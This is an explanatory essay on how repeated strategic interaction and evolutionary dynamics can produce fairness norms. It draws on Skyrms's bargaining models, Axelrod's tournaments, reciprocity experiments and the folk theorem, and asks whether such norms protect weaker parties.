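# How repeated strategic interaction produces fairness norms, and whether those norms protect weaker parties

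## What is a fairness norm, and what would it be to hold one for its own sake?

A fairness norm is a shared rule for dividing benefits and burdens that most members of a group follow and expect others to follow. Everyday examples include splitting a bill evenly among friends and taking turns at an unpleasant chore. Economists, biologists and philosophers have tried to explain how such rules arise without assuming that anybody is already fair-minded. They usually use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviour spreads through a population when its members copy or inherit whatever has worked. Most of the explanations assume that people are roughly equal and will meet again. Their implications are much less clear for a weaker party, meaning someone who can do little to help or harm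 the other side.

### Two people and a cake

Suppose two people get a chocolate cake by luck. Neither has a better claim to it, and if they can't agree on how to share it, the cake will spoil and both will go without. The philosopher Brian Skyrms posed this problem in a 1996 book on the social contract, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives it exact rules. The cake has, say, ten slices, and each person names a number of slices. If the numbers add up to ten or less, each person gets the number they named. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

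The two people are the players. A strategy is a player's complete plan for the game, which here is just a number, and a payoff is what the player ends up with. Payoffs can include anything a player cares about, such as the other person's happiness, but modellers usually begin by counting only the player's own slices.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Five slices each is an equilibrium because a player who switched to six would get nothing, and one who switched to four would give up a slice. Seven and three is an equilibrium for the same reason, as is every other pair of demands that adds up to ten. Even ten and ten is an equilibrium, since a player facing a demand for the whole cake gets nothing whatever they ask for. Most people find the even split obvious, but self-interest and the idea of equilibrium don't single it out,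 and the puzzle is to explain what does.

Evolutionary models don't assume that players reason their way to an answer. The modeller treats each strategy as a type of individual and tracks how common each type is. These shares can change through imitation, for example. After everyone plays, each person looks at someone else at random and, if that person earned more, switches to their strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. In a large population, this imitation produces the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than average. In the simplest version, a strategy with share $p$ and payoff $W$ has the share $pW/\overline{W}$ in the next round, where $\overline{W}$ is the average payoff.

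Suppose, for example, that a quarter of a population asks for four slices, half ask for five, a quarter ask for six, and people meet at random. Those who ask for four always get it, so they average 4. Those who ask for five get nothing only when they meet someone who asks for six, so they average 3.75. Those who ask for six succeed only when they meet someone who asks for four, so they average 1.5. The population average is 3.25, so in the next round the three groups make up 30.8%, 57.7% and 11.5% of the population. Asking for five is now the best of the three strategies, even though nobody in the population has any view about fairness. It averages about 4.4 slices, against 4 for asking for four, because fewer people ask for six.

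The arithmetic stays the same if the payoffs are surviving offspring. Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, allows the dynamics to represent genetic change, cultural change or social learning, and denies that anything in the analysis implies that behaviour is innate. The imitation version is awkward because people cannot copy a strategy that nobody is using.

### Three games

Dividing a windfall is only one kind of problem, and researchers on fairness lean on three games in particular.

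In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses to cooperate or to defect. Both get $R$ if both cooperate and $P$ if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $T$ and the cooperator gets $S$, where $T > R > P > S$. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a player earns one more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both players get 2 if they both defect and 3 if they both cooperate. Theorists often add the condition that $(T+S)/2 < R$, so that two players who meet repeatedly can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

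The cake problem is an instance of the Nash demand game. Each player makes one final claim on a good. If the claims add up to no more than the total, each player gets what they claimed. Otherwise, both get the disagreement point, which is what each has without an agreement. In the cake problem, that is nothing for either player, but in other bargains it may be more than nothing and may differ between the players.

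In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests a division, and a responder either accepts it or refuses it. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. The responder cannot make a counter-offer.

Any of these can also be a stage in a repeated game, where the same players meet many times and can respond to what happened earlier.

### What makes a regularity a norm

Skyrms writes in *Evolution, Norms, and the Social Contract* that "norms are conventions that are backed by sanctions." A convention is a pattern that people keep to because others do. Skyrms borrows an example from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in which two men row a boat in time with each other although neither has promised anything. A sanction is a penalty for breaking the pattern. Courts impose some sanctions, while others are just social pressure.

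Fairness norms often need sanctions, whereas some conventions more or less enforce themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) contrasts using a local sign language with living under a norm of cooperation. Someone who uses the local sign language has every reason to keep using it, since a private one would be useless. But someone who lives under a norm of cooperation may gain by not cooperating when everyone else cooperates and nobody is looking.

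Sanctions can't fully explain norms, however. Anthropologists have described norms that carry none, and people who punish rule-breakers usually give something up to do so, which means one must then explain why they bother. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues instead that people prefer to follow a norm provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it. Those others may or may not be ready to punish. This account also covers norms that are hard to see in behaviour. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that starving hunters among the Ik people went out alone so that nobody would be there to claim a share of the catch. An observer who only counted acts of sharing would have found few and might have concluded that the Ik had no sharing norm, even though the hunters were going out alone to avoid one.

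"Norm" is a descriptive word here, so explaining how a norm spread does not mean recommending it. Groups have had norms that discriminate against women and minorities, and Skyrms remarks that existing social contracts are not altogether admirable.

### Motive and scope

The hunters knew the rule and wished it did not apply to them. So a person can live under a fairness norm, and even obey it, without caring about fairness. Instrumental fairness is acting fairly only because it serves some other goal. Intrinsic fairness is valuing fair treatment for its own sake, even when that means giving something up. Hume described the instrumental motive: "I learn to do a service to another, without bearing him any real kindness," because a service in return is likely to follow. The economist Joel Sobel (2005), in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, calls this instrumental reciprocity, in which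 people return a kindness to maintain a profitable relationship or build a reputation for reliability.

The line between intrinsic and instrumental motives is not always clear. *A Theory of Impartial Justice* (Gerry Cross, 2001) recounts a dispute about this between the philosophers Brian Barry and David Gauthier. Barry held that purely self-interested people will look for ways to break their agreements without getting caught. Gauthier answered that people do best in the long run if others trust them, and that by far the best way to seem trustworthy is to be trustworthy. Suppose Gauthier is right, and someone sets out for selfish reasons to become a fair person, and succeeds. That person now values fairness for its own sake, but acquired that motive for instrumental reasons. Natural selection could produce the same combination if a real liking for fairness spread because it helped people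 survive and reproduce. So knowing why a disposition spread isn't enough to tell us what the people who have it want.

Fairness norms also differ in scope, that is, in who is owed fair treatment. Conditional fairness is fair treatment given only to those who can return it, withhold something or retaliate. Philosophers have defended limits of roughly this kind. Hume thought that we owe gentleness, but not justice, to animals wholly in our power. John Rawls tied distributive justice to participants in a cooperative venture for mutual advantage. A standard worry, noted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on justice, is that this leaves out seriously disabled people, isolated communities and future generations. Scope can also depend on group membership. In a bargaining model by Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Peyton Young, which Skyrms describes, each agent carries one of two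 visible tags. One possible outcome is that agents with the same tag split equally, but when agents with different tags bargain, those with one tag always demand two-thirds and those with the other settle for one-third.

A person's motive for being fair need not determine whom they treat fairly. Sincere people may be fair only to some, and calculating people may be fair even to those who are of no use to them.

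| | Fair only to those who can reciprocate | Fair to everyone, the weak included |
|---|---|---|
| **Instrumental motive** | A trader deals honestly with regular suppliers, who will be needed next year, and overcharges tourists, about whom the suppliers don't care. | A landowner treats a helpless tenant well because the neighbours are watching and their good opinion is valuable. |
| **Intrinsic motive** | A club member would rather lose money than take too much from a fellow member, and never wonders what the cleaners earn. | An executor hands an infant heir the full inheritance, although nobody else has seen the will. |

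The club member sincerely values fairness, but that does not protect the cleaners. The tenant does quite well under a landowner who doesn't care about fairness, at least while the neighbours remain. Sincerity is therefore neither enough to protect the weaker party nor strictly necessary. The top row also differs from the bottom row in what fixes the scope. If the trader moved to a town where suppliers shun anyone who cheats tourists, the trader would start to behave like the landowner without any change in values. The club member's scope depends on what the club member values, so a change of audience would not obviously alter it.

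Barry's *Theories of Justice* sorts theories of justice by a similar pair of ideas, mutual advantage and impartiality. Justice as mutual advantage is the view that the rules of justice are those from which every participant gains, while impartiality means giving people's interests the same weight however powerful or useful those people are. Some philosophers, including Kai Nielsen, deny that justice as mutual advantage is a kind of justice.

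### Telling the four apart

The trader, the landowner, the club member and the executor all behave alike when they deal openly with equals they expect to meet again. To tell them apart, an observer has to remove the reasons for being fair one at a time. It helps to look at interactions that nobody else observes, final rounds that the players know are final, and partners who cannot retaliate.

| Situation | Trader | Landowner | Club member | Executor |
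|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal partner, more rounds to come, others watching | fair | fair | fair | fair |
| Equal partner, known last round, nobody else will learn of it | unfair | unfair | fair | fair |
| Powerless partner, others watching | unfair | fair | unfair | fair |
| Powerless partner, nobody else will learn of it | unfair | unfair | unfair | fair |

The second row needs both of its conditions. In a last round, the partner can no longer retaliate but can still tell others, so a person who values a good reputation will keep behaving well. Even an equal can't retaliate in a last round, so someone who was fair only to people able to retaliate at that moment would stop. The club member in the table is assumed to care about equals as a class, even when they can't retaliate.

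The most familiar of the three tests is whether people follow a norm when unobserved. They often do, even when the chance of detection is close to zero, and fear of sanctions can't explain that. But a single private act of fairness could come from habit rather than from valuing fairness for its own sake. Bicchieri suggests that people learn a norm in small groups where others do watch and punish, then follow it by default in new situations until it becomes plain that they lose more than they gain by it. Fairness that persists after people have had time to notice what they give up would be better evidence that they value it for its own sake.

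The known last round has a different problem. Cooperation tends to fall at the end of a repeated game, but a player who stops then might have cooperated only for future gain, or might be willing to cooperate but expect the partner to stop. Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, separated these explanations using a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first and the game had a 60% chance of continuing after each round. Before learning whether the current round was the last, the second mover stated a choice for each of four cases: the partner cooperates or defects, and the game goes on or ends. The experimenters could therefore compare how the same person would respond to a cooperating partner if the game went on and if it ended.

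A third of the second movers' plans were to return cooperation while the game continued and to defect at the end. Only 6% were to return cooperation and punish defection whether or not the game continued, and 44% were to defect throughout. Most of those who cooperated at all therefore seem to have had an instrumental motive, though the evidence is a little less one-sided when every plan is counted, since 21% of the choices for a last round repaid a partner who had cooperated. There were only thirty second movers, so the 6% amounts to about two people and is not a reliable estimate of how common intrinsic fairness is. The study's method is more valuable than these figures. *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity* (Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter, 2014) used a different repeated game, in which a generous player accepts a loss, and also found behaviour broadly in line with selfish calculation about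 future favours, with past kindness playing a subtler part.

Neither player in Reuben and Suetens's game was weak in any lasting way, so the results are evidence about motive but not about scope. A test of scope needs a partner who can never retaliate and has no friends, court or public to retaliate for them. That last condition is hard to arrange. If an employer pays a departing day labourer in full in a town where labourers tell each other how they were treated, we can't tell from the payment alone whether the employer is acting like the landowner or like the executor.

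## Why does reciprocity pay when agents meet repeatedly?

A trader has a reason to deal honestly with regular suppliers because he will need them next year. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how much he could gain by cheating today and how much next year matters to him by comparison. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a way to quantify this tradeoff.

### When a threat is enough

Suppose two players meet repeatedly, with no fixed last round. In each round, a player gets $T = 5$ for defecting alone, $R = 3$ for mutual cooperation, $P = 1$ for mutual defection and $S = 0$ for cooperating alone.

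The discount factor, $\delta$, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to the next round relative to this one. It combines impatience with doubt about whether there will be a next round. A player who values a point next round at 90% of a point now, and who sees an 80% chance that the game continues, has a discount factor of $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. A round $t$ steps away has weight $\delta^t$.

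Now suppose both players follow a simple rule, which theorists call grim trigger: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect forever. If neither ever defects, each earns

$$R + \delta R + \delta^2 R + \dots = \frac{R}{1-\delta}.$$

A player who defects today gets $T$ once. After that the partner always defects, so the best the player can do is defect too and collect $P$ in every later round. The total is

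$$T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}.$$

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by $1-\delta$ gives $R \ge (1-\delta)T + \delta P$, which rearranges to

$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

With these payoffs the threshold is $(5-3)/(5-1)$, or one half. At exactly one half, both plans are worth 6 points. At 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5, while at 0.4 cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7. The payoff $S$ is not in the formula, but it makes the threat believable. Once both players are defecting, a player who went back to cooperating alone would get 0 instead of 1, so each has a reason to keep punishing.

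Reciprocity can break down when both players know which round is last. If the game ends after round 200, neither player can be punished later for defecting in that round, so both defect. A threat to defect in round 200 therefore can't deter defection in round 199, and both defect then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) point out in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that defecting throughout is the only equilibrium, yet experiments and everyday experience suggest that people often cooperate in long games with a known end. They describe an explanation that several economists had recently proposed, in which players aren't sure what their partners are like. Two selfish players may both do best to cooperate until near the end if each sees even a small chance that the other will return cooperation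 against their own interest. The argument for constant defection therefore requires players to know the end date and be confident that they are all selfish and can all follow the reasoning.

Even without a last round, the threat makes cooperation possible but not inevitable, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium. Skyrms works through a population with only two strategies. One is always to defect. The other is tit for tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying whatever the partner did in the previous round. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a 60% chance of another round, the expected totals are:

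| | Partner plays tit for tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 7.5 | 4 |
| **Always defect** | 7 | 5 |

The better response to either strategy is to play the same one, so whichever is common enough takes over. On these figures, tit for tat spreads only if more than two-thirds of the population already use it, and a population that starts half and half ends up defecting. If the chance of another round rises to 90%, the tipping point falls to one-ninth, but that still doesn't explain how tit for tat reaches one-ninth of the population in the first place. A few reciprocators could get started if they mostly dealt with each other, in families for instance, but then the explanation depends on who meets whom as well as on repetition.

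### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod wanted to know what strategy would do well against whatever clever people might devise, so he invited them to submit computer programs to a tournament. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports that the entrants to the first tournament were mainly experts in game theory. The field consisted of their fourteen programs and one that chose at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in each round, and the highest total score won. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would earn 600 points each, and two that always defected would earn 200 each.

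Tit for tat, which the game theorist Anatol Rapoport submitted, was the simplest program entered and won with an average score of 504. The random program came last with 276. The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning that they never defected first.

Axelrod then published the results and invited new entries. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes this second tournament, whose 62 entrants could learn from the first. This time they did not know how long each game would last, so no move was known to be the last. Tit for tat won again. Axelrod credited its success to being nice, quick to retaliate, quick to forgive and easy for others to understand.

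Tit for tat only copies its partner's previous move, so in any single match it can at best tie and at worst finishes five points behind. It would have come last if the programs had been ranked by how many opponents they beat. It won the tournament by scoring well with many partners while other programs got stuck in long cycles of retaliation.

Tit for tat won twice, but the evidence for not defecting first is a good deal stronger than the evidence for tit for tat in particular. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015; this Rapoport is Amnon, not Anatol) reanalyzed the first tournament's scores. The nice programs, those that never defected first, nearly all earned about 600 points against each other, so two programs that weren't nice largely settled the order among them. Against one of these, tit for tat earned 597 points, while the other seven nice programs earned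 between 307 and 433. Rapoport and his colleagues also split the fifteen programs into three groups of five in every possible way and sent each group's winner to a final. Tit for tat won only 11% of these tournaments and a rival nice program won 30%, but nice programs together won 99.7%.

The second tournament's result holds up better, within limits. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving original code running and repeated the contest 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the reruns. Most of the rest went to a more elaborate relative by Otto Borufsen, which can break out of cycles of retaliation. Programs cooperated about 75% of the time, an unusually high rate, probably because many entrants had read about tit for tat and designed their programs to cooperate with it. When Knight and colleagues put the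 original programs into a field of 272 strategies, Borufsen's was the best of the originals but came sixteenth overall. Most of the strategies above it had been trained by machine, and they seem to have done well partly by exploiting weaker opponents.

### What mistakes change

Programs in the tournaments never defected by accident, but people make mistakes and misread each other. Suppose two tit-for-tat players, Ann and Ben, are cooperating when Ann defects by accident. In the next round, Ben copies her defection while Ann copies his earlier cooperation. The round after that, they swap. They keep alternating, averaging 2.5 points a round instead of 3, until another mistake either restores cooperation or leads to mutual defection. In the long run, according to *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas*, they do as badly as two players who choose at random, who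 would average 2.25 points a round here. Grim trigger does even worse, because a single mistake ends cooperation permanently.

Knight and colleagues tested this by randomly reversing 1% of moves in the second tournament. Cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and tit for tat dropped out of the top ten. They note that the test is a little unfair to the entrants, many of whom would have planned for mistakes if the rules had included them.

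One remedy is generous tit for tat, which overlooks each defection with some probability $g$, but $g$ can't be too high. A patient partner who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gets 5 points instead of 3 in the first round, a gain of 2. With probability $1-g$, generous tit for tat retaliates in the next round, and the partner gets 0 instead of 3, a loss of 3. Defecting therefore brings no expected gain as long as $3(1-g) \ge 2$, so generous tit for tat can overlook up to a third of defections. Tit for two tats retaliates only after two defections in a row. Its forgiveness is more predictable, so a partner can defect every other round and never be punished.

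Another remedy is contrition, in which a player who has defected by mistake accepts the other's retaliation without retaliating in turn, so the retaliation ends after one exchange. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* found that generosity works very well among players who have not adapted to mistakes, and that contrition works even better among players who have adapted to them.

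A third strategy, win-stay lose-shift, repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 and changes it if it earned 1 or 0. If Ann and Ben both play this way and Ann defects by accident, Ben gets 0 and switches to defecting, while Ann gets 5 and keeps defecting. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperating. In the simulations in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993), this strategy did better than tit for tat. But it does poorly against someone who always defects, because it tries cooperating again every other round. And if it defects by accident against someone who never retaliates, it gets 5 and keeps defecting.

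No strategy is best against every set of partners. The successful ones usually retaliate, but they also have some way to stop.

### Reciprocity among strangers

All of this assumes that the same two people meet again and remember what happened. In a large town they often won't, but indirect reciprocity, which means helping those known to have helped others, can still sustain cooperation. It depends on information about how people have treated others, which the day labourers provided when they told each other how an employer had treated them.

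Suppose that helping someone costs the helper $c$ and is worth a larger amount, $b$, to the person helped. If two people face this choice together, $T = b$, $R = b - c$, $P = 0$ and $S = -c$, so the threshold from before becomes $\delta \ge c/b$. Among strangers, a person who refuses to help saves $c$ today. The price is losing $b$ next round, if the next potential helper has heard about the refusal and refuses in turn. Let $q$ be the chance that the news gets through, and suppose that people who have heard nothing help anyway. Then helping pays when

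$$\delta q \ge \frac{c}{b}.$$

If help costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the recipient, and the discount factor is 0.9, helping pays only if news of how someone behaved reaches their next potential helper at least 37% of the time. Gossip can therefore sustain cooperation even if most people miss it. *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* similarly found, through an exhaustive search of possible rules, that a population can be quite cooperative when relatively few people know each other's reputations, as long as its members help those of good or unknown standing and refuse those of bad standing.

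People also need a rule for judging what they hear about others. The simplest, image scoring, counts helping as good and refusing as bad, so people who refuse to help a cheat damage their own reputations. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports that later theorists found image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable once people make mistakes. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa then identified eight rules that can, now known as the leading eight. Under these rules, a person in good standing can refuse to help someone in bad standing and remain in good standing. An observer therefore has to know the other person's standing as well as what the potential helper did.

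Reciprocity based on reputation also requires people to agree on a rule for judging one another. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* points out that standard models give everyone the same rule, although experiments show that people's rules differ. A refusal that looks justified to one neighbour may therefore look mean to another. The shared rule also determines whose treatment counts. If the landowner's neighbours did not care how tenants were treated, gossip would not help the tenant, however quickly it spread.

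### What repetition leaves open

So far, reciprocity has earned both players the same reward, 3 points each. The folk theorem shows why repetition doesn't guarantee this equality.

The theorem depends on two ideas. A pair of average payoffs is feasible if the players can produce it by mixing the game's outcomes in some proportion over time. A player's floor is the lowest average payoff the other side can hold them to when they respond as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma the floor is $P$, or 1 point, because a player can always defect and get at least that. For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin proved that any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player more than their floor can result from an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, if both are patient enough. Anyone who departs from the agreed pattern of play is punished for a limited time, and the threat is credible because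 the players have reason to carry it out. With three or more players, the theorem needs an extra condition that makes it possible to reward the punishers.

Repeated play can also sustain very unequal arrangements. Suppose Ann defects in every odd round while Ben cooperates, and both cooperate in every even round. Ann alternates between 5 and 3 points, averaging 4, while Ben alternates between 0 and 3, averaging 1.5. If either departs from the pattern, both defect forever. The same threat of retaliation that sustains cooperation between equals now gives Ben a reason to accept exploitation, because if he stops cooperating in the odd rounds, he ends up with only 1 point a round.

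This arrangement takes more patience than the equal one. Ben is most tempted to break it in the even rounds, when he could take 5 points just before a round in which he gets nothing. He resists only if his discount factor is at least about 0.84, compared with 0.5 under equal sharing. Some unequal deals therefore fail even when the players are patient enough to sustain the equal one. As the players become more patient, equal sharing loses this advantage, and Ann can push Ben's average down almost to 1 while hers rises to about 4.3.

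Ann and Ben have the same options and the same payoffs, so neither is stronger, and they could swap places and still be in equilibrium. Repetition explains why they might keep to an arrangement, but it explains very little about which arrangement that will be. The economist Ken Binmore (2006) builds his theory of fairness on this gap. He argues that fairness norms evolved as a way of choosing one of the infinitely many efficient equilibria in the repeated game that our prehuman ancestors played. If he is right, fairness norms serve to bring everyone to the same equilibrium, but we still need to explain why that would so often be the one with equal shares.

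## Why would a population settle on equal shares?

In *Evolution of the Social Contract*, Skyrms describes an experiment in which Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen asked people to divide a dollar, and all of them agreed on fifty-fifty. The result was unsurprising, although self-interest alone doesn't single out the even split. Skyrms argues that if people tend to copy whatever has worked for others, the habit of asking for half will often replace the alternatives, whether or not anybody thinks it fair.

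### Two places to settle

In Skyrms's model, members of a large population meet at random in pairs and play the Nash demand game over a cake. To keep the mathematics simple, he allows only three demands. Modest people ask for a third of the cake, fair people for half and greedy people for two-thirds. The table shows how much each type gets when paired with each of the three types.

| | Partner is modest | Partner is fair | Partner is greedy |
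|---|---|---|---|
| **Modest** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Fair** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Greedy** | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

If $m$ is the share of modest people in the population and $g$ the share of greedy people, the average payoffs are

$$W_{\text{modest}} = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad W_{\text{fair}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-g), \qquad W_{\text{greedy}} = \tfrac{2}{3}m.$$

When everyone is fair, everyone gets half. A modest newcomer would get a third and a greedy one nothing, so neither strategy can spread.

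A population can also get stuck at half modest and half greedy. The modest get a third every time, and the greedy average the same because they get two-thirds half the time and nothing otherwise, so neither type gains by copying the other. A newcomer who asks for half succeeds only with the modest and averages a quarter. The mix also recovers from small disturbances. If the greedy rise to 60% of the population, their average falls to about 0.27, less than the third the modest still get, and their numbers shrink again.

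Theorists call a stable mixture like this a polymorphism. It wastes a third of the cake on average, because two greedy people lose the whole cake in a quarter of meetings, and two modest people leave a third of it unclaimed in another quarter.

Which of these states a population reaches depends on where it starts. Asking for half beats asking for a third only while fewer than a third of the population are greedy. Suppose 60% are modest, 10% fair and 30% greedy. Fair players earn 0.35 on average, slightly more than modest players, but greedy players earn 0.40. After one round of copying, more than a third of the population are greedy, and from then on fair players earn the least and gradually disappear. If the population instead starts with 40% modest and 30% of each other type, fair players earn the most and eventually take over.

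In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) estimated how often each kind of outcome evolves. They ran the replicator dynamics on the ten-slice game, which allows more demands, from 100,000 randomly chosen starting mixes.

| Where the population ended up | Runs out of 100,000 | Average slices per person |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone asks for 5 | 62,209 | 5 |
| Some ask for 4, the rest for 6 | 27,469 | 4 |
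| Some ask for 3, the rest for 7 | 8,801 | 3 |
| Some ask for 2, the rest for 8 | 1,483 | 2 |
| Some ask for 1, the rest for 9 | 38 | 1 |

In each of the mixed populations, both types earn the same on average, which is whatever the less demanding type asks for. The even split was by far the most common result, occurring in 57% to 63% of runs in simulations with coarser or finer slices. Very unequal demands rarely survived. But these percentages are based on treating every starting mix of demands as equally likely, and nobody knows what mix real societies started from.

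### When like meets like

A population is much more likely to settle on equal shares if people meet their own type even slightly more often than they would by chance. Fair people gain from this, because two of them share the whole cake. Greedy people lose, because two of them get nothing. It makes no difference to modest people, who get a third whoever they meet.

Skyrms represents this tendency with a number $e$ between 0 and 1. A person whose type makes up a share $x$ of the population meets that type with probability $x + e(1-x)$ instead of $x$, and meets other types correspondingly less often. If $e$ is 0.2, people of even a very rare type meet their own type about a fifth of the time. Greedy people now clash more often, so the mixed population balances at three-eighths greedy and five-eighths modest. A fair newcomer to that population meets another fair person 20% of the time and a modest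 person 50% of the time, and so averages $0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.35$. Everyone else averages 0.33, so fair people multiply. By the same arithmetic, fair people can spread in the mixed population whenever $e$ is greater than one-sixth.

Skyrms shows in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models* that when $e$ is 0.2, any population that contains some fair people ends up entirely fair. The wasteful mixture of modest and greedy people is still an equilibrium, but it lasts only if nobody asks for half.

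### Mistakes and neighbours

Mistakes can also move a population out of a wasteful mixture. Suppose people occasionally try a demand at random. In a population of 10,000 playing the ten-slice game, the most common mixture has about 6,667 people asking for four slices and 3,333 asking for six. Asking for five pays better than asking for four when fewer than 2,000 people ask for six. So if 1,334 of the people asking for six happened to try five at the same time, the population would shift to the even split. Mistakes can also move a population out of the even split, but at least 2,000 people would have to make them at once, because with fewer mistakes asking for five still pays best.

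The economist Peyton Young analyzed this kind of difference in 1993. If each person errs independently with a small probability $\varepsilon$, the chance of 1,334 errors at once shrinks roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^{1334}$, and the chance of 2,000 at once in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2000}$. As mistakes become rarer, escapes in both directions become rarer, but escapes from the even split decline much faster. Young proved that as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the population spends almost all its time at the even split, which he called the stochastically stable equilibrium.

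This takes a very long time. If each of the 3,333 greedy people had a one-in-ten chance of trying five in a given round, about 333 would do so, and there would almost never be a round in which 1,334 did. Alexander and Skyrms doubt that a result with such a long wait explains much. The outcome may also depend on what kind of mistakes people make. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010) studied bargaining games in which people experiment only with demands that would benefit them if adopted as the convention, and found that a different convention may then survive in the long run. Greedy people who experimented only in their own favour would never try asking for less, which the escape in the example requires.

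Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 simulated people on a 100-by-100 grid, and each played the ten-slice game with the eight people around them. Each person then copied their most successful neighbour if that neighbour had done better than they had. The even split took over in more than 99.5% of runs, and took about sixteen rounds on average, compared with forty-six under the replicator dynamics. All the exceptions started with fewer than seventeen people asking for five slices.

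The outcome depends on how people do at the edges between groups. When a block of people who ask for five slices borders a region of people who ask for four or six, block members one row in from the border deal only with their own kind and earn 40 slices from their eight neighbours. Even the best-placed person asking for six gets six slices from each of five neighbours on their own side and nothing from the three in the block, for a total of 30. The block members they face earn 35. Nobody in the block has a reason to switch, while the people opposite start asking for five, so the block grows.

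Someone who asks for nine slices can do better for a while, earning 45 from five neighbours who ask for one. But then all the neighbours copy that person, and people asking for nine end up surrounded by each other. Within two more rounds, the even split is more common than it was before the neighbours switched.

When Alexander and Skyrms replaced the fixed neighbours with strangers drawn at random each round, the even split won only 68% to 70% of the time under either of two copying rules. It wins more often with fixed neighbours because people with the same habit form clusters, and so meet each other without anybody arranging it.

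### Who would avoid whom?

Much therefore depends on whether people really do tend to meet their own type. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, argue that Skyrms had no good reason to apply this tendency equally to all three types. If demands ran in families and relatives mostly dealt with each other, everybody would tend to meet their own type. But Skyrms wants his explanation to cover social learning and deliberate choice as well as inheritance. If people chose their partners, fair people would look for each other, greedy people would avoid each other, and modest people would accept anyone.

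D'Arms and colleagues tested this in their own simulation. When only the fair favoured their own type, with $e$ at 0.2, the modest-greedy mixture became stable again. By Skyrms's formula, this is because a fair newcomer to the half-and-half population averages only 0.3, less than the one-third that existing players average. The fair could still spread if $e$ exceeded one-third, twice the earlier threshold.

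When the greedy also avoided each other to the same degree, the set of starting points that led to the mixture grew by about 67%. By the same arithmetic, a fair newcomer then averages a quarter again, as it would without sorting. The set grew by roughly another 13% when D'Arms and colleagues reduced the payoffs of players who were choosy about partners, which modest players never are.

Skyrms replies that his results don't require exactly the replicator dynamics and that his model is structurally stable, meaning that small changes to its equations leave the overall pattern of outcomes intact. This answers one worry about fragility, but D'Arms and colleagues made larger changes, cutting the sorting of two of the three types from 0.2 to zero or below. Skyrms also notes that a structurally stable model can still be badly wrong about the world. His model with Alexander avoids part of the objection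 because it places people on a grid, where they can't choose whom to deal with. The grid seems a reasonable description of farmers who share a well, but a poor one of traders who can take their business elsewhere.

Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999), in *Models and Reality*, also expect the greedy to seek out the modest, and add that Skyrms considered too few strategies. A person could toss a coin before each meeting and ask for a third on heads and two-thirds on tails. In a population of coin-tossers, everyone averages a third and a fair newcomer averages a quarter, so the population can get stuck with that strategy too. If people met their own type often enough, this would still favour the fair, who do better with each other than coin-tossers do. But Barrett and colleagues could not settle whether fairness or coin-tossing is more robust in a finite population, where chance also plays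 a part.

### Did our ancestors play this game?

Even a model that always ended in equal shares would explain real fairness norms only if people once faced the problem it describes. Barrett and colleagues doubt that early humans made simultaneous demands and lost everything if they asked for too much. D'Arms and colleagues are slightly less doubtful, because food may spoil while people argue over it, a fight may do more harm than the food is worth, or hunters may have to agree on shares before they set out. Such situations could have been fairly common, but they mostly arise among people who know each other and can choose their partners, which makes it harder to assume that greedy people would keep being paired with each other.

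Kitcher (1999), in *Games Social Animals Play*, raises a more basic doubt. When two of our ancestors came upon a fruit tree, one was usually strong or quick enough to take what it wanted. Bargaining can start only once something stops the strong from using force, and Kitcher thinks other group members stopped them. Two weak animals can drive off a stronger one if their combined strength is greater. They must then divide what they win, and the stronger of the two can demand more because it has a wider choice of allies. On this account, alliances came before bargaining, and the bargainers were often unequal and watched by others. This is a good reason to think that Skyrms's model leaves out something important. But Kitcher only sketches his account and expects the full mathematics to be messy, and he doesn't show that equal shares would fail to evolve.

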